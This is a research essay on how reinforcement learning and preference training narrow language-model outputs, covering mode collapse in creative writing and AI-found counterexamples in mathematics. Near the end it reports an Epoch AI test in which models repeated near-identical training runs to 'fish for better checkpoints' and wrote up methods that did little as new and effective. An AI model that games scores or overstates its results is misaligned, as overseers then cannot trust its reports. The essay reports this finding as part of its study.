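These results bear on a wider dispute about what reinforcement learning adds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argue that it mainly concentrates a model's outputs on correct answers that the base model could already produce. According to He and colleagues' summary of those experiments, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly reports that trained models generally lost access to more correct answers than they gained.

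Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability. If the verifier checks only a final number, some of several hundred attempts may reach it through bad reasoning. The Lean experiments avoid this problem because Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, and the base model still had a higher pass@k than the trained model when k was large.

*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, gives the main opposing evidence. They trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, periodically replacing the reference model with a copy of the current model. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed in every attempt.

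Replacing the reference model with the newly trained model between rounds loosens the restraint. Two full rounds of training with the same β have the same ideal result as one round with half the β. But training still multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded solutions by the same factor, so in theory two correct solutions whose probabilities start at a ratio of 500 to 1 keep that ratio.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. Suppose a problem's only correct solution has a probability of one in a million under the base model. The solution has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts, so the problem would look unsolvable for that model in a test. But with β = 0.05, the best possible result of training would give the solution a probability of 99.8%. For any practical purpose the model has gained an ability, though one could call this sharpening because the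 base model already gave the solution some probability.

The difficulty is finding the solution, because training can't reward it until it appears, and a batch of 32 attempts has about a 0.003% chance of including it. Training on related problems may make the solution more probable, which could be why long and varied training helps. The evidence suggests that short runs with standard methods mostly sharpen the model's existing distribution, and that this is not a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

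### Evidence for trusting likelihood

If training mostly sharpens the base model, much of the benefit should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sampled from a base model as if they had raised the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescaled, making probable answers even more probable.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution of one token at a time. In the earlier example of "She moved to", the model gave "San" 0.5 and "New" 0.4, but "New York" was the most probable complete answer. Ignoring other first words, a temperature of 0.25 picks "San" 71% of the time. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to the matching power, 4, gives "New York" 86%, because it includes the probabilities of the words that follow each first word.

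A mathematics problem has too many possible answers to list, so the method starts with one answer, repeatedly rewrites part of it, and accepts or rejects each change according to the model's own probabilities. It uses no verifier, reward or further training, but it takes much more computation per answer. Karan and Du report that it nearly matched GRPO on mathematics, beat it on programming problems, and kept more variety across repeated attempts.

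This is the strongest evidence in this area for relying on likelihood. The base model's probabilities for whole solutions indicated correctness well enough to replace most of what a trained model learns from a verifier. Choosing probable solutions is therefore sound for standard problems with one right answer.

Sampling from a power of the base model's distribution does not help a particular correct solution to which the base model assigns low probability. If the base model makes one correct solution 500 times as likely as another, an exact sampler at a power of 4 would make it more than 60 billion times as likely, whereas training with a KL penalty would ideally leave the ratio unchanged.

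## Creative writing after preference training

No proof checker or test suite can mark a poem or a joke as correct, so developers train models for this kind of writing on people's choices between replies. The resulting chatbots often give nearly the same answer every time to a request that thousands of different answers would satisfy. This concentration of a trained model's outputs on a few of the many good answers is called mode collapse.

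### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, sampling 50 replies per request from each model. The paper describes 25 of the models in detail. They compared the replies' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while random pairs of replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

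Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the random pairs are too easy a comparison. Any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity. They looked at pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The original rate is still two to three times as high, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

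Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that *Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers for comparison. They found rivers in 90% of the metaphors for time they examined from 43 of the original models, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared models with eight of the researchers, who each answered 100 prompts. As a group, the researchers gave more varied answers than most of the models. Their names for a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains included Jumpy, Oolong, Teazle and Greg. Four of five replies from GPT-4o were "Silver Mist", "Silvermist" (twice) and "Luna Mist". Eight colleagues at one university are a small and similar group, so a wider sample of people would probably vary more.

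For the main test, the researchers drew ten replies per prompt from 20 models at a temperature of 1. A classifier grouped replies if a reader who had seen one would gain little from another, and it agreed with human labels 79% of the time. The usefulness score in the table adds up the quality of the replies, giving nothing for repeats and less weight to later replies.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Usefulness out of 10 |
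|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

### Newer models

All of those models are now old. In the broadest recent test, *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. Parikh counted exact matches, which avoids the dispute over embeddings. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

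"Serendipity" ranks 113th in general frequency among the 122 words the models gave, so the models are not just choosing common words. A word that is improbable in ordinary text can be the most probable answer to a particular request.

Parikh scores each model by how common its answers are among those of all the other models. Converted into percentages, the scores mean that a typical GPT-3.5 answer matched about 24% of the other models' answers, compared with about 42% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The figure rose from 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 46% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Claude models became more conventional up to Opus 4.5, which reached 50%, but some later ones are less conventional, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at about 25% and Claude Fable 5.1 at about 41%.

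In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used embeddings and longer answers and also found a significant fall in variety over three years of model releases.

People also favour certain answers, but less strongly. In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Wenger and Kenett similarly found that models' responses to standard creativity tests were more like one another than people's were, according to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026).

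### Base models against their trained versions

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base model Llama 3.1 with four versions of it that went through instruction training, preference training or both.

They first collected 1,500 answers from each model to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were fairly even, with a slight lean towards 7. Meta's own chat version answered 7 most of the time. The four trained versions' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's.

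The models then played rock paper scissors against a program that was given the probability of each of their moves and played the best counter. A perfectly random player would break even. Per hundred rounds, the larger base model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's chat version lost 50 more than it won.

In a test closer to ordinary use, West and Potts generated four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones with the base model and two trained versions, then asked people which poem was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on each of the four topics but never the most pleasant. Its winning coffee poem begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one of the competing poems begins "Rich aroma fills the air".

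Only one of the base model's poems was also a favourite. Across the contests, people's preferences were almost uncorrelated with originality (−0.08) and moderately correlated with pleasantness (0.34). The study is small, with five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests why training on preferences might reduce originality.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a mechanism that they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, a reward learned from their choices will favour typical text even when it is no better. The researchers use the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a reply is, and write the reward as

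R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where R_true is the reply's real merit, π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias.

The previous section showed that the best result of training with a KL penalty of strength β is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β). Putting the biased reward into that formula takes two steps:

1. The exponential splits into e^(R_true(y)/β) and e^((α/β) log π_ref(y)). The second part equals π_ref(y)^(α/β).
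2. Multiplying by the π_ref(y) already in the formula gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(R_true(y)/β).

Suppose two jokes are equally funny, and the base model is ten times as likely to tell the first. With an unbiased reward, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the ratio becomes 100 to 1. At a power of 4, the ratio is 10,000 to 1, and the second joke practically disappears because the reward is acting as a soft likelihood threshold, although nobody designed it to.

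To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An increase of two standard deviations in a reply's probability relative to its rival raised its chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

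These numbers cannot go straight into the formula because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For replies of n tokens, the power that matches the estimate is 1 + α/(nβ). With 200 tokens and a β of 0.1, the power is 1.03, rather than the 6.7 the original formula would give. With a β of 0.001, it is about 3.9. The bias seems to be real, but whether it is large enough to cause mode collapse depends heavily on the training settings.

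Equally correct replies can also differ in quality. Fluent, well-organised replies are probably more helpful as well as more likely under the model, so α may partly measure quality. *Verbalized Sampling* includes a second check on four preference datasets, where five base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability about 52 to 62% of the time. This tendency was consistent but modest, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the datasets.

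Reward models can also give different scores to replies that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 replies and found that reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating among replies of similar quality. Some of that drop is inevitable, because correlations shrink when quality varies little. But training with a weak KL penalty can turn even small, arbitrary differences in reward into large differences in probability.

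### Collapse before preference training

Mode collapse often begins before preference training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured how similar replies were after each training stage in two families of open models. Replies were already very similar after instruction training, with average similarity above 0.7 for most requests. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly.

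They then tried to teach a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, an unusual metaphor by training it on about 1,000 examples, one of which called time "a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". Asked for a metaphor about time, the trained model did not use the sandwich and wrote about a river 48% of the time. When the single example instead used a comparison the model already tended to make, that comparison's share of the responses rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The model adopted an implausible comparison only after training on the example five to seven times.

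Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction training reveals and amplifies preferences the base model already has. Parikh also found that instruction training was the largest single step towards the common answers. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which instruction training preserved variety and preference training reduced it. The studies measured different things, and both stages may contribute.

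The same paper describes a case in which the habit did come from training data. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its fine-tuning data. Thousands of similar stories can affect a model, though a single odd sentence may have little effect.

Typicality bias therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the explanations lead to largely the same prediction, that preference training mostly favours answers the base model already favoured.

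### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In the paper's example, five separate requests for one joke all produced the same joke, about coffee that "got mugged", while a single request for five produced five different jokes.

The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is one particular joke when the prompt asks for a joke but a varied list when it asks for a distribution. This fits a finding from earlier work, reported in *String Seed of Thought* (2025), that models can often describe a distribution accurately but struggle to pick answers that follow it.

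The table gives average diversity across the models tested, measured with embeddings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list. For jokes, adding probabilities accounts for only about a tenth of the total improvement. Probabilities seem to matter more for stories. On a four-point scale, human raters scored the variety of single answers at 2.74, lists at 2.76, and the version with probabilities at 3.06.

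*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little or no benefit from also asking for probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. When allowed up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of the known answers if asked only for all of them, and 84% if also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 89% and 90%, respectively.

The basic version of the method also lowered writing quality somewhat. A judge model scored its output about 3 points lower than single answers for larger models and 4 points lower for smaller ones. Asking the writing model to think step by step first removed most or all of this loss.

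A user can go further and ask for answers with a probability below, say, 0.01. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower limits produced more varied writing. This reverses the usual cutoff, which removes improbable outputs. However, the model writes these probabilities as part of its answer, and they may not match the ones it computes.

Other ways of prompting increase variety to different degrees. In *NoveltyBench*, telling a model to be novel barely helped, but three leading models of the time gave about as much variety as the human group when they were asked repeatedly for a different answer and could see their earlier ones. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more variety when a model thinks in a mixture of languages.

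Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models. Under the strongest ones, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% of the replies they could classify to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not measure quality.

Prompting recent models for variety has not made their outputs as varied as people's writing. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for varied teaching materials. The request cut the overlap in wording between outputs by 34%, but the outputs still overlapped 66% more than materials written by people. In mathematics problems, some of the improvement came from changing the numbers.

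### Why a higher temperature does little

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) found that a higher temperature made stories only slightly more novel, despite its reputation as the creativity setting. Temperature was more strongly linked to incoherence than to novelty.

A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely whether or not they are valid, so it weakens what the model learned about quality along with its preference for typical text.

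A cutoff can limit the damage from a high temperature, but the outputs may still repeat the same few ideas. When Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p to remove the tail, 81% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.7. West and Potts found that the trained models' problems with random numbers persisted after they adjusted for temperature.

Jiang and colleagues consider changes to training a crucial part of the solution, partly because users should not have to configure anything. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method reveals little about whether prompts work, and that a company could add prompts without involving users. The evidence supports Schaeffer and colleagues on that narrow point, but it does not show that prompts are enough, since GPT-5.2 still fell far short of human variety.

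### Training for variety, and mixing in the base model

If the reward contains an unwanted α log π_ref(y), one remedy is to subtract it, which would return the power in the formula to 1. Subtracting still more would favour rare answers over common ones of equal merit. Most methods of diversity-aware training aim at something like this without estimating α. *String Seed of Thought* describes several:

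- DARLING adds a learned measure of diversity to the reward.
- DivPO chooses its training comparisons so that rare but good replies win.
- A method by Slocum and colleagues separates the part of the KL penalty that rewards randomness from the part that keeps the model close to its reference, so that developers can set each one independently.

All of them need a way to tell a rare good reply from a rare bad one, which in creative writing usually means another learned reward with its own biases. The gains so far look moderate, as they did for the MARA reward correction in the previous section. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* found that further training increased variety in small open models more than prompting did, but it describes the gains from both as limited and superficial.

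A system can also combine a base model with its trained version, as in a 2025 paper on base-aligned model collaboration cited by Banayeeanzade and colleagues. The simplest method takes half the replies from each. If the trained model produces a common joke 100 times as often as a rarer one, and the base model 10 times as often, the mixture produces it about 19 times as often. But half of the replies would then come from a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions, so a practical system would have to use the base model more selectively or check its drafts.

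### Distinct answers that are also good

A model can produce many different answers by producing bad ones. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), by Shypula and colleagues, therefore counts only the variety among outputs that meet a quality standard. The researchers checked the quality of programs by running them and the quality of text with judge models. By this measure, preference training can increase diversity.

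Suppose a base model gives 80 different answers in 100 attempts, of which 16 are good, while a trained model gives only 30 different answers, of which 27 are good. The trained model is less varied by a raw count, but it gives a reader more good answers to choose from.

The *NoveltyBench* table shows the same pattern across model sizes. Llama 3.2 1B gave twice as many distinct answers as Llama 3.1 405B but had a lower usefulness score. Gemma 2 was an exception, as its smallest version beat its largest on both measures. Whether training adds or removes useful variety probably depends on how poor the base model's ordinary output was. The 27 good answers may also exclude the most original of the 16, as the poetry contest suggests.

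Sameness is harmless, or even desirable, when a user wants one answer. Medical and legal advice should not change each time someone asks. When asked five times for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid at least four times. A person would probably be as consistent, but eight people named eight different cars, whereas a single model may give millions of people the same advice.

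### Better stories, more alike

Experiments with human writers show this conflict between individual and collective benefit. According to Parikh's summary of a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, writers who had help from GPT-4 produced better stories, but the stories were more alike. People who use language models to come up with ideas also produce more similar ones, apparently without noticing.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* describes similar results for ideas developed with ChatGPT and for argumentative essays written with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on preferences. According to Parikh, the loss of variety in Padmakumar and He's essay study came from the preference-trained model. Their study is therefore the most direct link between preference training and what people write.

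An individual writer has little reason to avoid this loss of variety. Suppose 100 writers each have a different idea that readers would rate six out of ten, and a model offers them all the same idea, which readers would rate seven. Each writer does better by accepting it, but a magazine that receives all the stories gets one idea instead of 100. A service with many users could reduce the problem by generating a long list of good ideas once and showing each writer a different part of it.

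## New hypotheses and proofs: searching with a checker instead of a likelihood threshold

Researchers now ask language models for ideas much as those writers did. A new hypothesis or proof may be improbable just because nobody has written it down before, but unlike a story idea, it can be right or wrong. When it is easy to check, a system can accept or reject it based on the check and ignore its probability.

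### Research ideas before and after a trial

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On average, reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.8. They rated the model's ideas slightly lower than the experts' for feasibility.

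As a group, the model's ideas were far less impressive because most were near-duplicates. The system generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic, removed the near-duplicates and ranked the remaining 200 or so in a tournament. Each distinct idea had come up about twenty times on average, so an idea can look new to an expert and still be quite probable under the model. If the 4,000 had been independent draws, any idea with a probability of at least 0.00075 would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing, so most of the ideas that never appeared were probably rarer than that.

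*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) tested the quality of the ideas by having 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ones, some from experts and some from a model. Reviewers then scored the results. The table gives the average change in score from idea to finished project, as reported in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

| Measure | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
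| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the trial, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the experts', scoring them 6.00 against 4.83. Afterwards the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' 4.78, though that difference was not statistically significant. Many ideas that sounded new turned out worse than they looked, which gives some support to people who distrust unusual ideas. But neither study measured how probable an idea was under the model, so their results don't show whether the improbable ones did better or worse than the rest.

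A successor, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (July 2026), examines the whole collection of ideas instead of single ones. It compares the spread of ideas that models produce with the spread in papers written by people.

### A conjecture that most experts believed

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives twelve. For large n, Erdős found a more finely spaced grid that gives slightly more pairs than a grid with unit spacing. He conjectured that no arrangement could give many more, which would rule out n^(1+δ) pairs for any fixed δ above zero as n grows.

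OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. The company describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the team asked the model whether Erdős was right, and it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. Outside experts have seen only an edited version of that reasoning. The announcement does not give the sampling settings.

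Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version with their comments, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They state that the model generated the proof "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The proof was later translated into Lean. The research group Epoch AI reports that 18 pages became 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

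In their comments, Timothy Gowers and Thomas Bloom explain why people had missed the answer. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but never about disproving the conjecture, because he considered it very likely to be true. Bloom says a human discoverer would have needed time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith in generalising Erdős's grid to other number systems, and enough knowledge of an advanced branch of number theory to complete the proof.

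Even someone with all four might have given up. Erdős's grid can be built from the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The natural next step is to use a more complicated number system and let the range of points grow. Will Sawin shows that this gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests that a whole sequence of systems would help. The model instead kept the range fixed and used increasingly complicated number systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of something similar, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

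Experts thought the idea was improbable, but the model may not have assigned it a low probability. Arul Shankar, who read the edited reasoning, reports that most of it was an attempt to build a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine mathematicians would also have found one if someone had persuaded them to look.

A surprising conclusion can also become probable as a model works through the argument for it. Suppose a model gives the statement "the conjecture is false" a probability of 0.05 at the start and 0.99 after a long, valid argument. A sampling cutoff applies to each token given everything before it, so no ordinary cutoff would remove the conclusion after that argument. But a cutoff could remove one of the few unusual steps needed to get there, such as the first suggestion to let the number system grow.

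### Measuring surprise in hints

Gowers proposes a way to measure how hard a proof is to find, which makes the link with probability explicit. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints, coded as k bits, that would let the expert reconstruct the proof in time t. An expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible series, so the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

Ten bits of hints correspond to 1,024 possibilities, about the same as looking for an idea with a probability of 0.001, and twenty bits correspond to about a million. A hint contains more bits when it is more surprising. "Look for a counterexample" gives five bits to an expert who thinks the conjecture has a 1 in 32 chance of being false, though it may look like one bit because the only alternative is to look for a proof.

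Gowers guesses that the hints for the unit distance problem would be fairly short, because much of what the proof needs was already in the literature. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier proof of a related problem would have needed many more hints. On this account, models had an advantage in 2026 where an idea was unlikely but not astronomically unlikely, and Gowers did not expect progress to stop there.

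Wood adds a caution about counting successes. The published proof does not show how often models have claimed to prove something and been wrong.

### A counterexample that fits in a post

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its general form from 1939, concerns maps that move points in space according to polynomials. Under the conjecture, another polynomial map can undo such a map if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This condition ensures that the map never folds or crushes the space around any point.

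In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map in three dimensions that meets the condition but cannot be undone. He had used the company's model Claude Fable 5, and credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with suggesting the problem. The map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

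Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero.

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. He points out that a determinant for polynomials of this size would normally have up to about 1,300 non-constant coefficients, all of which must vanish. The map consists of three polynomials, and a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust.

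The map makes more sense in hindsight. Tao explains that it can be built from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic with three different linear factors can be written as such a product in three ways, depending on which factor is kept separate, so three starting points lead to the same result. In late July, outsiders could not tell whether the model had followed that route because, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, neither the prompts nor the model's output were public.

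Kevin Buzzard, who works on formal proof in Lean, says in Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026) that the counterexample had been checked in Lean by the time he woke the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it separately with Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The conjecture remained open in two dimensions.

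### How search with a checker works

Some systems build the check into the search. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, looks for computer programs that solve a mathematical problem well. One of its problems asks for the largest set of points with no three in a line, on an eight-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction. It runs as follows:

1. People write a simple program for the problem and mark one function for the model to improve. Here the function gives every point a priority, and the program adds points in that order unless a new point would complete a line.
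2. The system picks earlier versions of the function, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt. The model writes a new version.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and counts the points in its set. It discards programs that crash, take too long or break the rules.
4. The system stores the surviving programs with their scores. It keeps several separate groups and from time to time replaces the worst groups with copies of the best programs from the others, so that one early success does not take over.
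5. The cycle repeats, up to millions of times.

FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than the previous best of 496. The model's probabilities affect which programs it generates, but not how the evaluator scores them.

With a checker, an idea needs to appear only once. By the pass@k formula, an idea with a probability of 0.001 per sample has this chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 samples:

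1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

If truncation has removed every wording of the idea, the chance is zero, even after 3 billion samples.

Feeding good results back into the prompt matters as much as the number of samples. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each with a probability of 0.001. One sample has a one-in-a-million chance of containing both, so 6,000 separate samples have about a 0.6% chance of success. If the evaluator gives a higher score to attempts that contain the first step, the system can use 3,000 samples to find that step, put it in the prompt and use 3,000 more to find the second. The chance of finding both is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. This works only if the first step raises the score by itself, so it doesn't help with a proof that scores nothing until its last line is in place.

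*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) applied a similar idea to proofs, where partial progress is harder to score. Its researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit distance problem for 15 rounds without internet access, after the result was public. The system carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. It arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution and wrote a 22-page draft. The test was easier than the original problem because the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, which is the first hint on Gowers's list.

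A search can also end too early because the model predicts that it will fail. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, after the prompt told it not to give up. Anthropic describes another case, in which a person mostly sent Claude messages such as "keep going" while it worked towards a new result in number theory. Anthropic thinks this helped Claude get past some initial scepticism. Copies of Claude then reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. Such scepticism works differently from a likelihood threshold but has a similar effect, because it stops the model from making attempts that could be checked.

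### A measurable goal that models missed

Having a score to aim for does not guarantee a discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method designed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen this method, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

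Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal running times it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also exploited noise in the score. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best ones, in Fable 5's words "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will be about 1.9 points above its average. A wider search makes this problem worse because it produces more lucky scores, but a proof checker avoids it because its results don't vary randomly.

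A shortage of ideas cannot be the whole explanation, because newer models also fell short of the human method even though their training data probably included it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among the models by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried it and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is also a bottleneck. The test covers only one human method, so it is narrow evidence about invention in general.

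*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a related test that had no simple score. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a likelihood threshold. The duplicated research ideas could come from preference training, the prompt or the model's original distribution. The mathematical successes cannot show that low prior probability is harmless, because nobody has reported how probable the key steps were or how many comparable ideas never appeared. A direct test would run the same search with stricter and looser thresholds, then count the distinct solutions that pass the checker at each threshold.

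### Hypotheses without a cheap checker

Most hypotheses take far longer to check than the Jacobian counterexample: months or years for a proposed drug or a theory of inflation. Even the execution study needed 43 researchers to try a few dozen ideas, one each, so trying 3,000 ideas the same way would take 3,000 researchers.

The usual substitute for a checker is a judge, either a person or a model, who predicts which ideas will work. When good ideas are rare, most of the ideas an imperfect judge accepts can be bad. Suppose 3 of 3,000 ideas are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad. It will accept about 150 bad ideas and at most three good ones, so fewer than 2% of the accepted ideas are good, even though a judge that accurate would be useful for sorting ordinary proposals. Making the judge stricter helps only if it still accepts the unusual good ideas. A judge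 that relies on resemblance to past successes will tend to reject them, which brings the likelihood threshold back as part of the evaluation.

Direct evidence on how model judges treat novel research is scarce. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites work by Shin and colleagues in which model-written paper reviews focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. A judge that ignores novelty, rather than penalising it, would rate a routine paper and an original one equally if both were sound, although the original one might lose marks for having less earlier work to support it. The typicality bias found in ratings of chatbot replies suggests a direct penalty for novelty, but nobody has shown that this bias carries over to research.

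A judge can wrongly reject a new result. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes an exchange from days after the Jacobian counterexample appeared, in which the writer asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before it was found. Claude replied that the premise was wrong and that no counterexample existed, though it did ask for a source. Its training data probably predated the discovery. Claude could have checked the arithmetic if someone had given it the counterexample itself, but for a claim about history or medicine, it might have had only its expectations to go by.

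Judges can also be too easily impressed. Wood warns that it will often be easier for models to convince people they have a proof than to produce a correct one. In the Epoch AI test, both write-ups described methods as new and effective even though those methods did little, and the researchers had to check every result.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* leaves open whether models could learn to predict the outcome of an experiment, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists this among its unsolved questions. Such a predictor would be trained on past experiments, so it would probably be least reliable for ideas unlike them. A laboratory could measure this problem by spending part of its budget on ideas the judge rejected. If it ran ten experiments a month, it might choose eight by the judge's ranking and two at random from the rejected ideas. After four years it would have tested 96 rejected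 ideas, which is enough to notice if the judge often rejected good ones, but probably too few if only one in a thousand were good.

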